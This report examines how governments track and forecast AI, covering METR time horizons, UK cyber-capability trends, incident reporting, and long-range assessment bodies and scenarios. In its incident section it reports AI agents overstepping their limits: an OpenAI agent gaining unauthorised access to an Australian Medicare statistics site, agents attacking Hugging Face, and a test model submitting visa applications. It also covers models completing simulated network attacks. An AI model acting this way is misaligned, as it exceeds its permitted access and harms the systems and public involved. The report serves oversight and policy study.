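1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)*ᵇ*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *b* is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, a 50% chance with a two-hour task and a 20% chance with an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

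To find the trend, METR fits a steady rate of growth to the horizons of the best models over time. If the horizon grows from *h*₁ to *h*₂ in *m* months, the doubling time is

*m* / log₂(*h*₂ / *h*₁).

A rise from one hour to eight hours in 21 months is three doublings, or one every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found about the same rate from 2019 onwards, with signs of faster growth since 2024. The UK's institute later calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

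An official who knows only a model's horizon cannot tell whether it will succeed at a particular task of about that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time at another third.

Most of METR's tasks are also well-defined technical work. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for such work. A labour ministry therefore can't use the published trend to predict when AI could replace its clerks.

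### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

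To simplify, suppose all 31 long tasks take 12 hours, only those tasks determine the curve, and *b* is 1. The estimated horizon is then 12 hours times the ratio of successes to failures.

| Long tasks completed | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 of 31 | 11 hours |
| 18 of 31 | 17 hours |
| 25 of 31 | 50 hours |
| 28 of 31 | 112 hours |
| 31 of 31 | No upper limit |

Three extra successes raise the estimate by about half in the middle of the range, but more than double it near the top. A few badly designed tasks could have the same effect. Errors in the human completion times also make the estimate less reliable. METR (2026) guessed that correcting these errors might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out no cut at all or one as large as 60%.

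METR could add longer tasks, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. If three people each attempted 20 tasks of 40 hours, they would need 2,400 hours of skilled work. Evaluating a new model also takes METR at least one to two weeks, and it skips some models. Its list in May 2026 had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

Other tests lose their usefulness in the same way. Sarma and colleagues say that AI models often reach the top scores on a leading benchmark within two years of its release. They recommend tests with new questions every month, and others whose questions developers never see. They also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s.

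### How much notice did the UK's cyber tests give?

The UK's AI Security Institute applies the time-horizon method to hacking, and its record is a good test of whether monitoring can provide a warning. The institute estimates the length of security task that the best models complete 80% of the time. It limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the model can do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the institute published in May 2026, describes how the estimates changed.

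| Date | Finding |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The horizon doubles every 8 months |
| February 2026 | The horizon has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| By May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are well ahead of both trends |

A security planner at a British power company might want to know when AI will reliably complete eight-hour hacking tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings. Those doublings would take 39 months at the November rate, until about the end of 2028, and 23 months at the February rate, until about the end of summer 2027.

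By May 2026, Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 had done so on five. With so few tasks, a model that could do only 80% of such tasks would still have about a one-in-four chance of completing all six. The planner's starting point is also rough, since Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend. Even so, the date projected from the February rate seems to have been more than a year too late.

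The institute had tested its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time always stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate therefore didn't depend heavily on any single past model, but an official could easily have mistaken this range for the uncertainty about the next model.

As with Sputnik, analysts correctly predicted the development but misjudged its timing. Readers of the November estimate had about half a year's notice that AI's hacking ability was growing fast, but would have expected the two models' performance to arrive years later than it did. The February estimate was internal, and officials who saw it had at most three months' notice. The public first saw it after both models had broken the trend.

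The institute also gave a more specific warning by testing Mythos Preview before its release. It found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no model had done before, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The test detected an existing capability rather than predicting a future one. The warning was still useful because Anthropic controlled access to the model, and companies could improve their security before similar models became widely available.

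Even that result soon went out of date. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that tests each model only once, before release, could miss improvements like these. It is also unclear whether the February estimate changed any policy. A change would have been more likely if ministers had already agreed to act when the doubling time fell below a certain figure.

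### Learning from incidents

Governments also collect reports of harm from AI systems in use. The main international database is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to search the world's news and group articles about the same event. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system led to harm, such as an injury or the disruption of an essential service, and a hazard if the system could plausibly have led to harm.

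The database is quick and covers countries with no reporting laws. But its totals can rise because journalists have become more interested in AI, even if incidents haven't become more common. It also can't include an event until somebody makes it public, and in one Australian case that took more than three months.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, software that carries out a task with little supervision, gained unauthorised access to a website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The harm was small, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The dates below come from that article, from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses documents released in November, and from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in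 June* (2026), a blog post that compiles press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has a record of the access by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the website | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's cyber intelligence service | 89 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 93 |
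| 24 September | The government tells the public | 98 |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

A law requiring companies to report such events within three days of finding them would have cut about 26 of the 84 days before the email. Most of the delay came earlier, because OpenAI took nearly two months to find the access. It found it only while reviewing past activity after a separate incident in July, in which its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. A reporting law would therefore help much more if companies also had to search for such events. Another nine days passed inside the Australian government before its own AI specialists heard.

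On 8 October Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August, and one in May. Officials processed none of them. On 9 October the White House began requiring AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the White House statement mentioned no penalties for companies that fail to comply.

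The EU's AI Act already requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But an AI agent accessing a website of aggregate statistics might not count as a serious incident, even though a government would learn something important from it about how agents behave.

### Unreleased models, untested uses and wider effects

Public testers usually see a model when its developer offers it to them, which may be long after the company's own staff start using it. Anthropic's model was still in testing when it applied for visas, so a government that examined only finished products would have missed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the use of independent evaluators, who could see models earlier, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them.

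Tests also cover only the uses somebody thought to include. Few testers would have thought to check whether a model would apply for visas. The scoring can hide problems too. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods score only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes along the way. An agent that broke into the Medicare website to answer a question about health statistics could have earned full marks on such a test.

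What happens after a release depends on people and organisations as well as the model. The UK institute's simulated networks have no defenders, and each attack begins with the intruder already inside. The results are therefore little help in judging how often a real attack would succeed against a well-protected company, or whether defenders would benefit more than criminals from the same tools. Adoption is just as hard to predict from laboratory tests. Testers who examined ChatGPT in November 2022 would have learned that it could write a passable essay, but not how quickly people would start using it.

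## Is long-range assessment weaker than near-term monitoring, and why?

Anyone can compare the UK AI Security Institute's estimates of AI hacking ability with how the next models performed. Long-range assessment, which looks about five years or more ahead, leaves much less to check. In the United States, it has also been easy to cancel. In 2025, officials ordered one long-range office to close, restored it seven months later with less money, and abolished another. But public records don't show that governments spend less on long-range work overall.

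### Money, mandates and output

The table compares two bodies that do near-term monitoring with three efforts that look further ahead.

| | Staff and money | Formal basis | Output | Access to decision makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (near-term) | Roughly $80 million a year | No law of its own | Regular test results and trend reports | Part of the science department |
| CAISSI, the US testing centre (near-term) | $10 million a year | Part of the Commerce Department | Has stopped publishing its test reports | Informal reports to a White House office |
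| Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, before March 2025 (long-range) | About a dozen staff and $20 million for research | Pentagon directive | Studies, many of them secret | Director advised the defence secretary |
| Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee (long-range) | The law provides no separate staff or budget | Act of Congress, until the end of 2027 | One report, due in January 2027 | The deputy defence secretary is a co-chair |
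| UK government's AI scenarios (to 2030) | No published figure | No law of their own | Editions published in 2025 and 2026 | Offered to every department |

The figures for the Office of Net Assessment come from a Washington think tank that opposed the office's closure (CNAS, 2025). The office's research budget was twice CAISSI's total budget, but it covered all kinds of military questions, so only part of it could have gone to AI. Near-term and long-range spending can't be properly compared, because governments don't appear to publish their spending on AI analysis by time horizon. Intelligence agencies keep most of their budgets secret, and the same civil servant may write both incident reports and ten-year scenarios.

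Legal mandates do not clearly favour near-term work either. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers, but the US Congress has also mandated a long-range AI committee.

The clearest difference is how often the public sees results. The UK's institute revised its view of AI hacking twice in the six months to May 2026, while *Global Trends*, the main American long-range assessment, came out every four years. A 20-year assessment doesn't need monthly updates, but the last edition appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT, and officials have since abolished the group that wrote it.

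### The Office of Net Assessment

President Nixon created the Office of Net Assessment in 1973 as the Pentagon's internal think tank. Its staff compared American forces with those of rivals and commissioned studies of what might matter 20 to 30 years ahead. CNAS credits the office with anticipating China's military challenge by several decades.

On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to reassign the Office of Net Assessment's staff and cancel its contracts. He also gave his deputy 30 days to plan a rebuilt office that would fit Hegseth's priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*. A Pentagon spokesman said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges", but that the Pentagon remained committed to forward-looking assessments.

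Officials and politicians had other complaints. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, had written to Hegseth in February to ask whether the Pentagon still needed the office. He suspected it of wasting money and wanted to know which net assessments it had produced since 2007. The day after the closure, a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", a phrase President Trump's supporters use for claims that his 2016 campaign worked with Russia. RSIS (2025) concludes from this that politics was at least part of the reason for the closure.

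An opinion piece in The Hill, *Eliminating the Pentagon's think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025), calls the closure of the Office of Net Assessment "vendetta-driven". RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025) argues that the closure shifted the Pentagon's attention to short-term priorities and made American leaders more likely to misjudge China.

Outsiders can't easily tell who was right about the office's value. It took on risky research that others in the Pentagon avoided, and The New York Times (2025) reported that this sometimes brought the military no tangible or immediate results. Many of its studies were highly classified, and some went to only one or two readers. Supporters can point to a famous success on China, but outsiders can't count the office's failed predictions.

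Hegseth restored the office in October 2025 with a smaller budget, but staff had already moved to other jobs and the office had lost its outside contracts.

### The end of *Global Trends*

The Strategic Futures Group was the long-range forecasting arm of the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies. The group's main job was to produce *Global Trends*. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, abolished it and rejected its draft of the next edition.

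Her office, ODNI, said in a fact sheet that the group had neglected its purpose and promoted a partisan agenda. It claimed that the draft broke professional standards of analysis and "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Poor analysis would be a good reason to rewrite the draft or replace the people who wrote it, but disagreement with the president's priorities would not, because a long-range assessment is useful partly when it warns that current priorities are wrong. ODNI does not appear to have published the draft, so outsiders can't check either claim.

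Gabbard also closed or shrank centres that monitored cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and foreign influence. ODNI said other staff already covered each of those subjects, but it named nobody who would take over long-range forecasting.

She also told IARPA, the agency behind the forecasting tournament and the FUSE programme, to fix "near-term gaps" instead of funding long-term ideas that might prove irrelevant. This is the clearest public evidence that an official deliberately moved money from long-range to near-term work.

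### A Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence

Congress moved in the opposite direction in December 2025, when it passed the yearly defence act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. DefenseScoop (2025) described it as a panel of "top brass" that would study the military implications of AGI.

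The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The law also names the second-in-command of each armed service and of the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, including those for intelligence and research, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The committee has six tasks:

- write a policy for using and controlling AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI;
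- analyse how AI models, chips and other technologies might lead to AGI;
- assess how America's adversaries might develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI;
- study how advanced AI would affect the work of military commanders;
- plan how the Pentagon should adopt and oversee AI, including how people could override it, and what money and staff it would need;
- develop defences against adversaries' use of advanced AI.

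The committee must meet at least once every three months. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. If the committee began on time and met only as often as the law requires, it would have about three meetings to cover all six tasks before the deadline.

The committee's members control budgets and can act on what they learn, an advantage the Office of Net Assessment lacked. But they are also some of the busiest people in the Pentagon. The committee is meant to look far ahead, yet it would last only 21 months because the law establishing it expires on 31 December 2027.

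It is unclear whether the committee has met. On 3 March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee's importance for competition with China (*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). According to LawAI, a research group on AI law, he asked for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans within 60 days. On 7 April, after the 1 April deadline, the Congressional Research Service described the committee's duties but did not say whether it existed.

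LawAI thinks the committee's chances could improve if even one or a few members of Congress stay interested, because the Pentagon has many other priorities. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have gone further by putting the Pentagon's chief AI officer in charge of preparing the department for AGI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as director of national intelligence. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that it answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, which gives it better access to them than any of the bodies in the table.

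The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, so its findings are due around 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the control of AI models.

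These subjects could include long-range questions, but the reported work mostly concerns present problems. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair, said the group was considering how the government could independently check companies' safety claims.

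Democrats doubted that the task force would last or achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. The Pentagon's steering committee has Congress's backing but seems to have received much less White House attention. The two groups could share findings fairly easily, since Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, is a vice chair of the task force and, by law, a member of the committee.

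### The UK's five scenarios

In June 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible futures for AI. The office had made its first set of scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, but did not publish them until April 2025.

To build the 2023 scenarios, the office picked five factors that were both important and very uncertain: AI capability, who has access to it, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It then defined two extreme outcomes for each factor, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that made no sense, such as a world where AI remains weak but nobody needs office workers. This left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

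In the 2026 edition, GO-Science keeps this method but treats job losses as a separate factor, because AI could spread widely without replacing many workers. It also rewrote all the evidence with the AI Security Institute and other experts. That evidence includes METR's time horizons, so this long-range work depends partly on near-term monitoring.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Effects |
|---|---|---|
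| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Few organisations rely on AI heavily, growth is small, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | AI spreads further, many workers lose their jobs, and security measures fail to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | The economy booms, people stay involved in most work, and countries agree on safety standards |
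| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most mental tasks | AI replaces many workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | The economy grows strongly, countries race at the expense of safety, and AI systems have hidden goals |

GO-Science wants departments to test their plans against each scenario, so the scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do in response. A labour ministry might find that a retraining scheme works in Augmented Growth, where many new jobs appear, but fails in Transformation Economy, where AI can do most of the jobs people would retrain for. Departments can also choose a future they want and work backwards from 2030 to find the steps that lead to it. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists further suggestions, such as asking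 how people in other countries would view each future.

GO-Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios and argues that more data or calculation can't remove this kind of uncertainty. Without probabilities, the scenarios are harder to use when money is short, because a department that can afford to prepare for only two futures needs some idea of which are likely. Although the five scenarios overlap, their three levels of capability do not, so GO-Science could have asked forecasters for the probability of each level without claiming to predict the whole future.

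GO-Science says that departments across government have used the earlier set and often ask for the scenarios, but it gives no example of a policy that changed as a result. The new scenarios also look only about four years ahead, down from seven in the 2023 set, because GO-Science kept 2030 as the end date.

### International reports

The International AI Safety Report is a shared review of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Nominees from 30 countries and representatives of the EU and the United Nations oversaw the first edition, which appeared in May 2024, according to DSIT, the UK's science department. DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) involved 100 experts, including people nominated by 33 countries and international organisations.

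Yearly publication soon proved too slow, so two short updates followed in October and November 2025, the first on new capabilities and their risks and the second on safeguards. The updates make the report more useful to officials who follow current systems. But it reviews existing research, so it isn't a substitute for a national assessment of how AI might affect one country's army or economy in 2040.

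In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members' main task is to write a yearly summary of the evidence without recommending policies. Like the safety report, these summaries could give governments a shared account of the facts, but each government would still have to work out what those facts mean for its own plans.

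### Why long-range work is easy to cut

Short political terms may make long-range assessment offices vulnerable, but they don't explain why two of them lost their places in 2025. Presidents have a reason to neglect the distant future, because they serve four years at a time and a study of the 2040s will mostly help somebody else. But ten American presidents with that same incentive kept the Office of Net Assessment through its first 51 years.

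Urgent incidents explain what new bodies study better than they explain the closures. Hegseth and Gabbard made their cuts in 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and broke into Australia's Medicare website. The Super Intelligence Force came after those incidents, and its interest in security breaches probably reflects them. Pressure to focus on the present also predates modern AI. When the Office of Net Assessment got a new director in 2015, the defence secretary wanted it to study near-term threats as well as distant ones.

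Long-range assessment is weaker partly because the Trump administration cut many offices. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, which checks whether new weapons work, had 94 staff before its cuts, 82 of them civilians, according to DefenseScoop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth kept 30 civilian posts. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. The Pentagon also merged two outside science boards, one of them 70 years old, to "streamline" their advice (Washington Technology, *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, 2026).

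Accusations of political bias played a direct part in both closures. Congress had already stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after Republicans won control and some of them called it wasteful and hostile to their party. Near-term bodies face the same accusations, as Gabbard's attack on the centre for foreign influence shows, but a testing body can often answer them by repeating a test in front of its critics. Nobody can do that for a report on the world in 2045, which also has to make assumptions about trade, alliances and climate that the governing party may reject.

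This lack of feedback is probably the most important weakness, because it makes every other pressure harder to resist. Suppose two offices each make 20 forecasts a year, spread evenly, with one forecasting six months ahead and the other 20 years. At the end of a four-year presidential term, the first can check about 70 of the forecasts it made during the term, and the second can check none. When Grassley asked what the Office of Net Assessment had produced since 2007, a 20-year forecast from that year was still two years from its end date. The office could have listed its studies, but could not yet have shown whether such forecasts were right.

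### The case for putting near-term work first

The view behind Gabbard's order to IARPA is reasonable, because forecasts of AI many years ahead have little proven accuracy, while a near-term test can reveal a weakness that officials can fix this month. A government with only a few people who understand AI may do more good by having them test the next model than by asking them to forecast AI in 2045.

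Defenders of long-range assessment usually reply that it does not have to predict dates. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon official, says he doesn't know how AI will develop over the next five years. He still thinks the US government should work through the choices in advance, because an obvious response to one danger can make another worse. For example, a crash programme to build AGI first might preserve America's lead but provoke a more dangerous race with China, while a ban on development might prevent one kind of disaster but let China move ahead. Officials can examine these trade-offs without knowing when AGI will arrive.

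Whether near-term work should come first also depends on how long a decision can wait. Suppose waiting a year causes a loss of *W*, and the year's new evidence has probability *p* of changing the decision and preventing a loss of *S*. Waiting is worthwhile on average if *pS* is greater than *W*.

For example, a labour ministry might be choosing a retraining scheme. Waiting a year would cost £20 million, with a 40% chance that the new evidence would save £200 million by showing that the scheme is wrong. The expected saving of £80 million exceeds the cost, so the ministry should wait and watch. A navy might be choosing the design of a warship that will serve until the 2060s. Waiting a year would cost £200 million, with only a 10% chance of saving £500 million. The expected saving of £50 million is less than the cost, so the navy should decide now. Its designers will have to assume something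 about AI in the 2050s, and without a long-range assessment they may assume that it will be much like today's.

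## How can forecasts be made to inform decisions?

A navy planning a warship for the 2050s needs long-range forecasts, but officials often ignore the forecasts they already have. For example, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market for their own staff for about ten years, but analysts hardly ever used it in their reports.

### Why analysts ignored the US prediction market

The market opened in 2010 on the agencies' classified network. Staff traded in points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, yet one insider estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime. To find out why, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022).

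No agency took permanent responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council took it on but later handed it back to IARPA, the research agency that had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that they shouldn't run a finished system, because the agency exists to develop new methods. The funding ran out in 2020.

The interviewees mostly blamed people and incentives, not technology. Many gave more than one reason.

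| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision makers did not see how a probability helped them choose |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and officials did not know how well the forecasts had done |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new tool |
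| Unclear methods | 8% | People distrusted a number when they could not see where it came from |

Some analysts may even have seen the market as a threat, because it gave junior analysts' views the same standing as senior analysts' and could have left a record of who had been wrong.

One interviewee argued that few big foreign policy decisions depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. That is true when both numbers lead to the same choice. A government that should prepare once the chance reaches 5% should prepare in either case, but one that should prepare only above 30% needs to know which number is right. Forecasters therefore need to ask officials what probability would change their decision before spending weeks refining an estimate.

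The percentages in the table are rough. Samotin and colleagues inferred many of the obstacles from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting projects permanent, which tends to draw answers about sponsors and budgets. All the interviewees already knew about the forecasting projects, so they may not be typical of intelligence staff.

Some of the doubts about accuracy were reasonable too. The evidence that the market beat analysts' reports comes from the study that Mandel disputed. The evidence for probability polls is stronger. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the Good Judgment Project beat the classified market by 25–30%. But none of the 25 interviewees knew of any attempt to put the polls' forecasts into a finished intelligence report, so better accuracy was evidently not enough to get them used.

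### Giving forecasts an owner and a user

Interviewees who mentioned lack of interest mostly thought that one senior official could overcome it by asking for forecasts. One interviewee suggested including some in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, because other offices would then want the same attention for their work. Sixty percent favored requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality.

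A senior supporter can leave or lose interest. Samotin and colleagues suggested housing a new platform in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), but the office abolished its own long-range forecasting group in 2025. Another interviewee preferred legislation because "unless it's in law, it's too loose."

The National Intelligence Council announced in 2021 that it would try crowd forecasting again. Ciocca and colleagues listed INFER as the council's new platform, which has since closed as well. They suggested Britain's Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model and advised the council to state probabilities as percentages, explain the context of each forecast, and add the use of forecasts to the standards that analysts follow.

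The Federation of American Scientists wants the officials who will use the forecasts to help write the questions. For example, a trade official deciding whether to renew a licence for chip exports needs a forecast about those chips before the licence expires. The federation also proposes giving officials a simple way to request forecasts and later reviewing how each forecast affected the decision. Such reviews might have helped the prediction market's supporters. Samotin and colleagues quote an interviewee who thought that a few stories of forecasts changing a decision would persuade more analysts than any study of accuracy.

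### Foretell: breaking a big question into measurable parts

Officials often want to know about something too broad to forecast directly, such as the future of US–China competition in AI. In 2020 CSET, the Georgetown centre that produces the Map of Science, tried to solve this problem on Foretell, the crowd forecasting platform that later became INFER. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explains the method.

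They began with two uncertainties, which gave them four possible futures for 2025. After consulting experts, they left out one as unlikely.

| | US–China tensions rise | US–China tensions fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry booms | *Tense Economic-Security Balance*: economic and security goals keep clashing | *Virtually Integrated*: companies hire remote workers around the world |
| AI industry declines | *Domestic & Securitized*: AI companies depend more on defence money | Left out |

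Next they listed trends that would point towards some of these scenarios and away from others, such as rising tensions or growing defence spending on AI. They then chose data series to stand for each trend. For tensions, they used US–China trade, the number of Chinese nationals receiving visas for people of exceptional ability, public opinion of China, and Chinese military flights into Japanese airspace.

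The crowd, mostly graduate students, forecast each series. Page and colleagues compared the forecasts with a projection from past data, using a measure they call *trend departure*:

(crowd forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval.

The crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the confidence interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of about 0.9 in the direction of more tension. This division makes a fall in steady data count for more than the same fall in volatile data.

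The other three departures were 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for military flights, so the average for tensions was about 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth would raise that average to 0.8. The crowd also expected a small rise in defence spending on AI. Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely.

That conclusion depended on judgement as well as numbers. The largest departure by far was 5.2, for software jobs that allow remote work, and it pointed to *Virtually Integrated*. A simple average of the trends listed for each scenario would have put *Virtually Integrated* first, at about 0.9, and *Tense Economic-Security Balance* second, at about 0.3. But the rise in remote work probably came from the pandemic and had little to do with relations between the United States and China. Page and colleagues chose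 not to average at this level because, with so few measures, averaging would have magnified any mistakes in choosing and weighting them.

### How Foretell's forecasts turned out

CSET later checked the first 16 of these forecasts whose outcomes became known. For US–China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd forecast was $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The crowd overestimated the fall in trade but came closer than the projection.

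Across all 16 questions, the crowd's average error was 0.34 on the trend-departure scale, compared with about 0.55 for the projections. The crowd was closer on eight questions and the projections on three, and CSET counted the other five as ties. Even if the two methods were equally good, the crowd would win at least 8 of the 11 untied questions about 11% of the time.

CSET urged caution because the sample was small and the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. Some questions also stayed open after the period they covered had begun, so forecasters could have looked at early data. CSET recalculated the crowd's forecasts from an earlier date for the questions most at risk, and this made little difference. Some questions also covered 2020, when forecasters could take the pandemic into account, but projections from earlier data could not reflect it.

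The crowd's forecast of defence spending on AI was among its worst. It expected Pentagon contracts and grants to rise well above the projection, but they came in below it. Higher defence spending was one of the two trends behind the conclusion that tensions would rise, so that conclusion had less support than it seemed to have in 2020. The test also covers only the data series and can't show whether they were a good way to tell the scenarios apart.

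CSET tried using crowd forecasts to settle disagreements between experts. It asked 17 people with a stake in the subject whether relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley would improve over five years, then had them forecast measures that might explain their answers. The optimists' forecasts differed clearly from the others' on three measures: Americans' confidence in the military, large technology companies' revenue, and the value of those companies' defence contracts. Nearly 400 crowd forecasters sided with the less optimistic group on all three.

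Officials can do more with a disagreement between two experts if they know which specific forecasts the experts disagree on. If the experts differ because one expects twice as much revenue, an analyst can look into revenue. But officials should check how accurate the crowd has been on similar questions before using its forecast to settle the disagreement.

### How much should one sign change a forecast?

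Suppose a labour ministry sees a 20% chance that AI will replace a large share of office workers by 2030. As an indicator, it watches whether the country's largest employers halve their graduate recruitment. The ministry thinks there is a 60% chance of this if AI is going to replace those workers, and a 20% chance if it is not, because a recession could have the same effect. In 100 imaginary cases, the numbers would be as follows.

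| | Scenario is coming | Scenario is not coming | Total | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers halve recruitment | 12 | 16 | 28 | 43% |
| They do not | 8 | 64 | 72 | 11% |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

The ministry should raise its estimate from 20% to 43% if employers halve recruitment, and lower it to 11% if they do not. The formula for flagged signals in a scanning unit also gives 43%.

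A dramatic sign can therefore leave a scenario less likely than not. How far it raises the estimate depends on how much more often the sign appears when the scenario is coming than when it is not. If a recession were more likely, so that employers had a 40% chance of halving recruitment even without the scenario, the same news would raise the estimate only to 27%.

A second indicator with the same probabilities would raise the ministry's estimate of the scenario's probability from 43% to 69%, but only if the two indicators were independent apart from their link to the scenario. A recession could cause both a fall in graduate recruitment and a fall in job adverts, and the second indicator would then add little evidence. Foretell's measures of US–China tensions had the same weakness, since the pandemic could reduce both trade and visas even if relations had not worsened.

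The 60% and 20% are judgements, and officials may be tempted to adjust them once they see the news. They can guard against this by writing both figures down before they know whether the indicator has appeared.

### When acting early pays

The ministry could spend £10 million now so that its benefits system can cope with a sudden rise in claims. This would avoid a £200 million loss if the scenario came true, so preparing is worthwhile on average whenever the scenario's probability is above 10/200, or 5%. The earlier formula for false alarms and misses gives the same answer, because a miss costs £190 million more than preparing would have.

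With a threshold of 5%, the indicator can't change the ministry's decision. Even if employers do not halve recruitment, the chance of the scenario is still 11%, so the ministry should prepare. If preparing cost £30 million, the threshold would be 15%. The ministry should then prepare if employers halve recruitment, when the chance is 43%, but not if they don't, so it might do better to wait and see what they do.

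The table shows the average gain in each case, compared with never preparing. A ministry that waits prepares only if employers halve recruitment.

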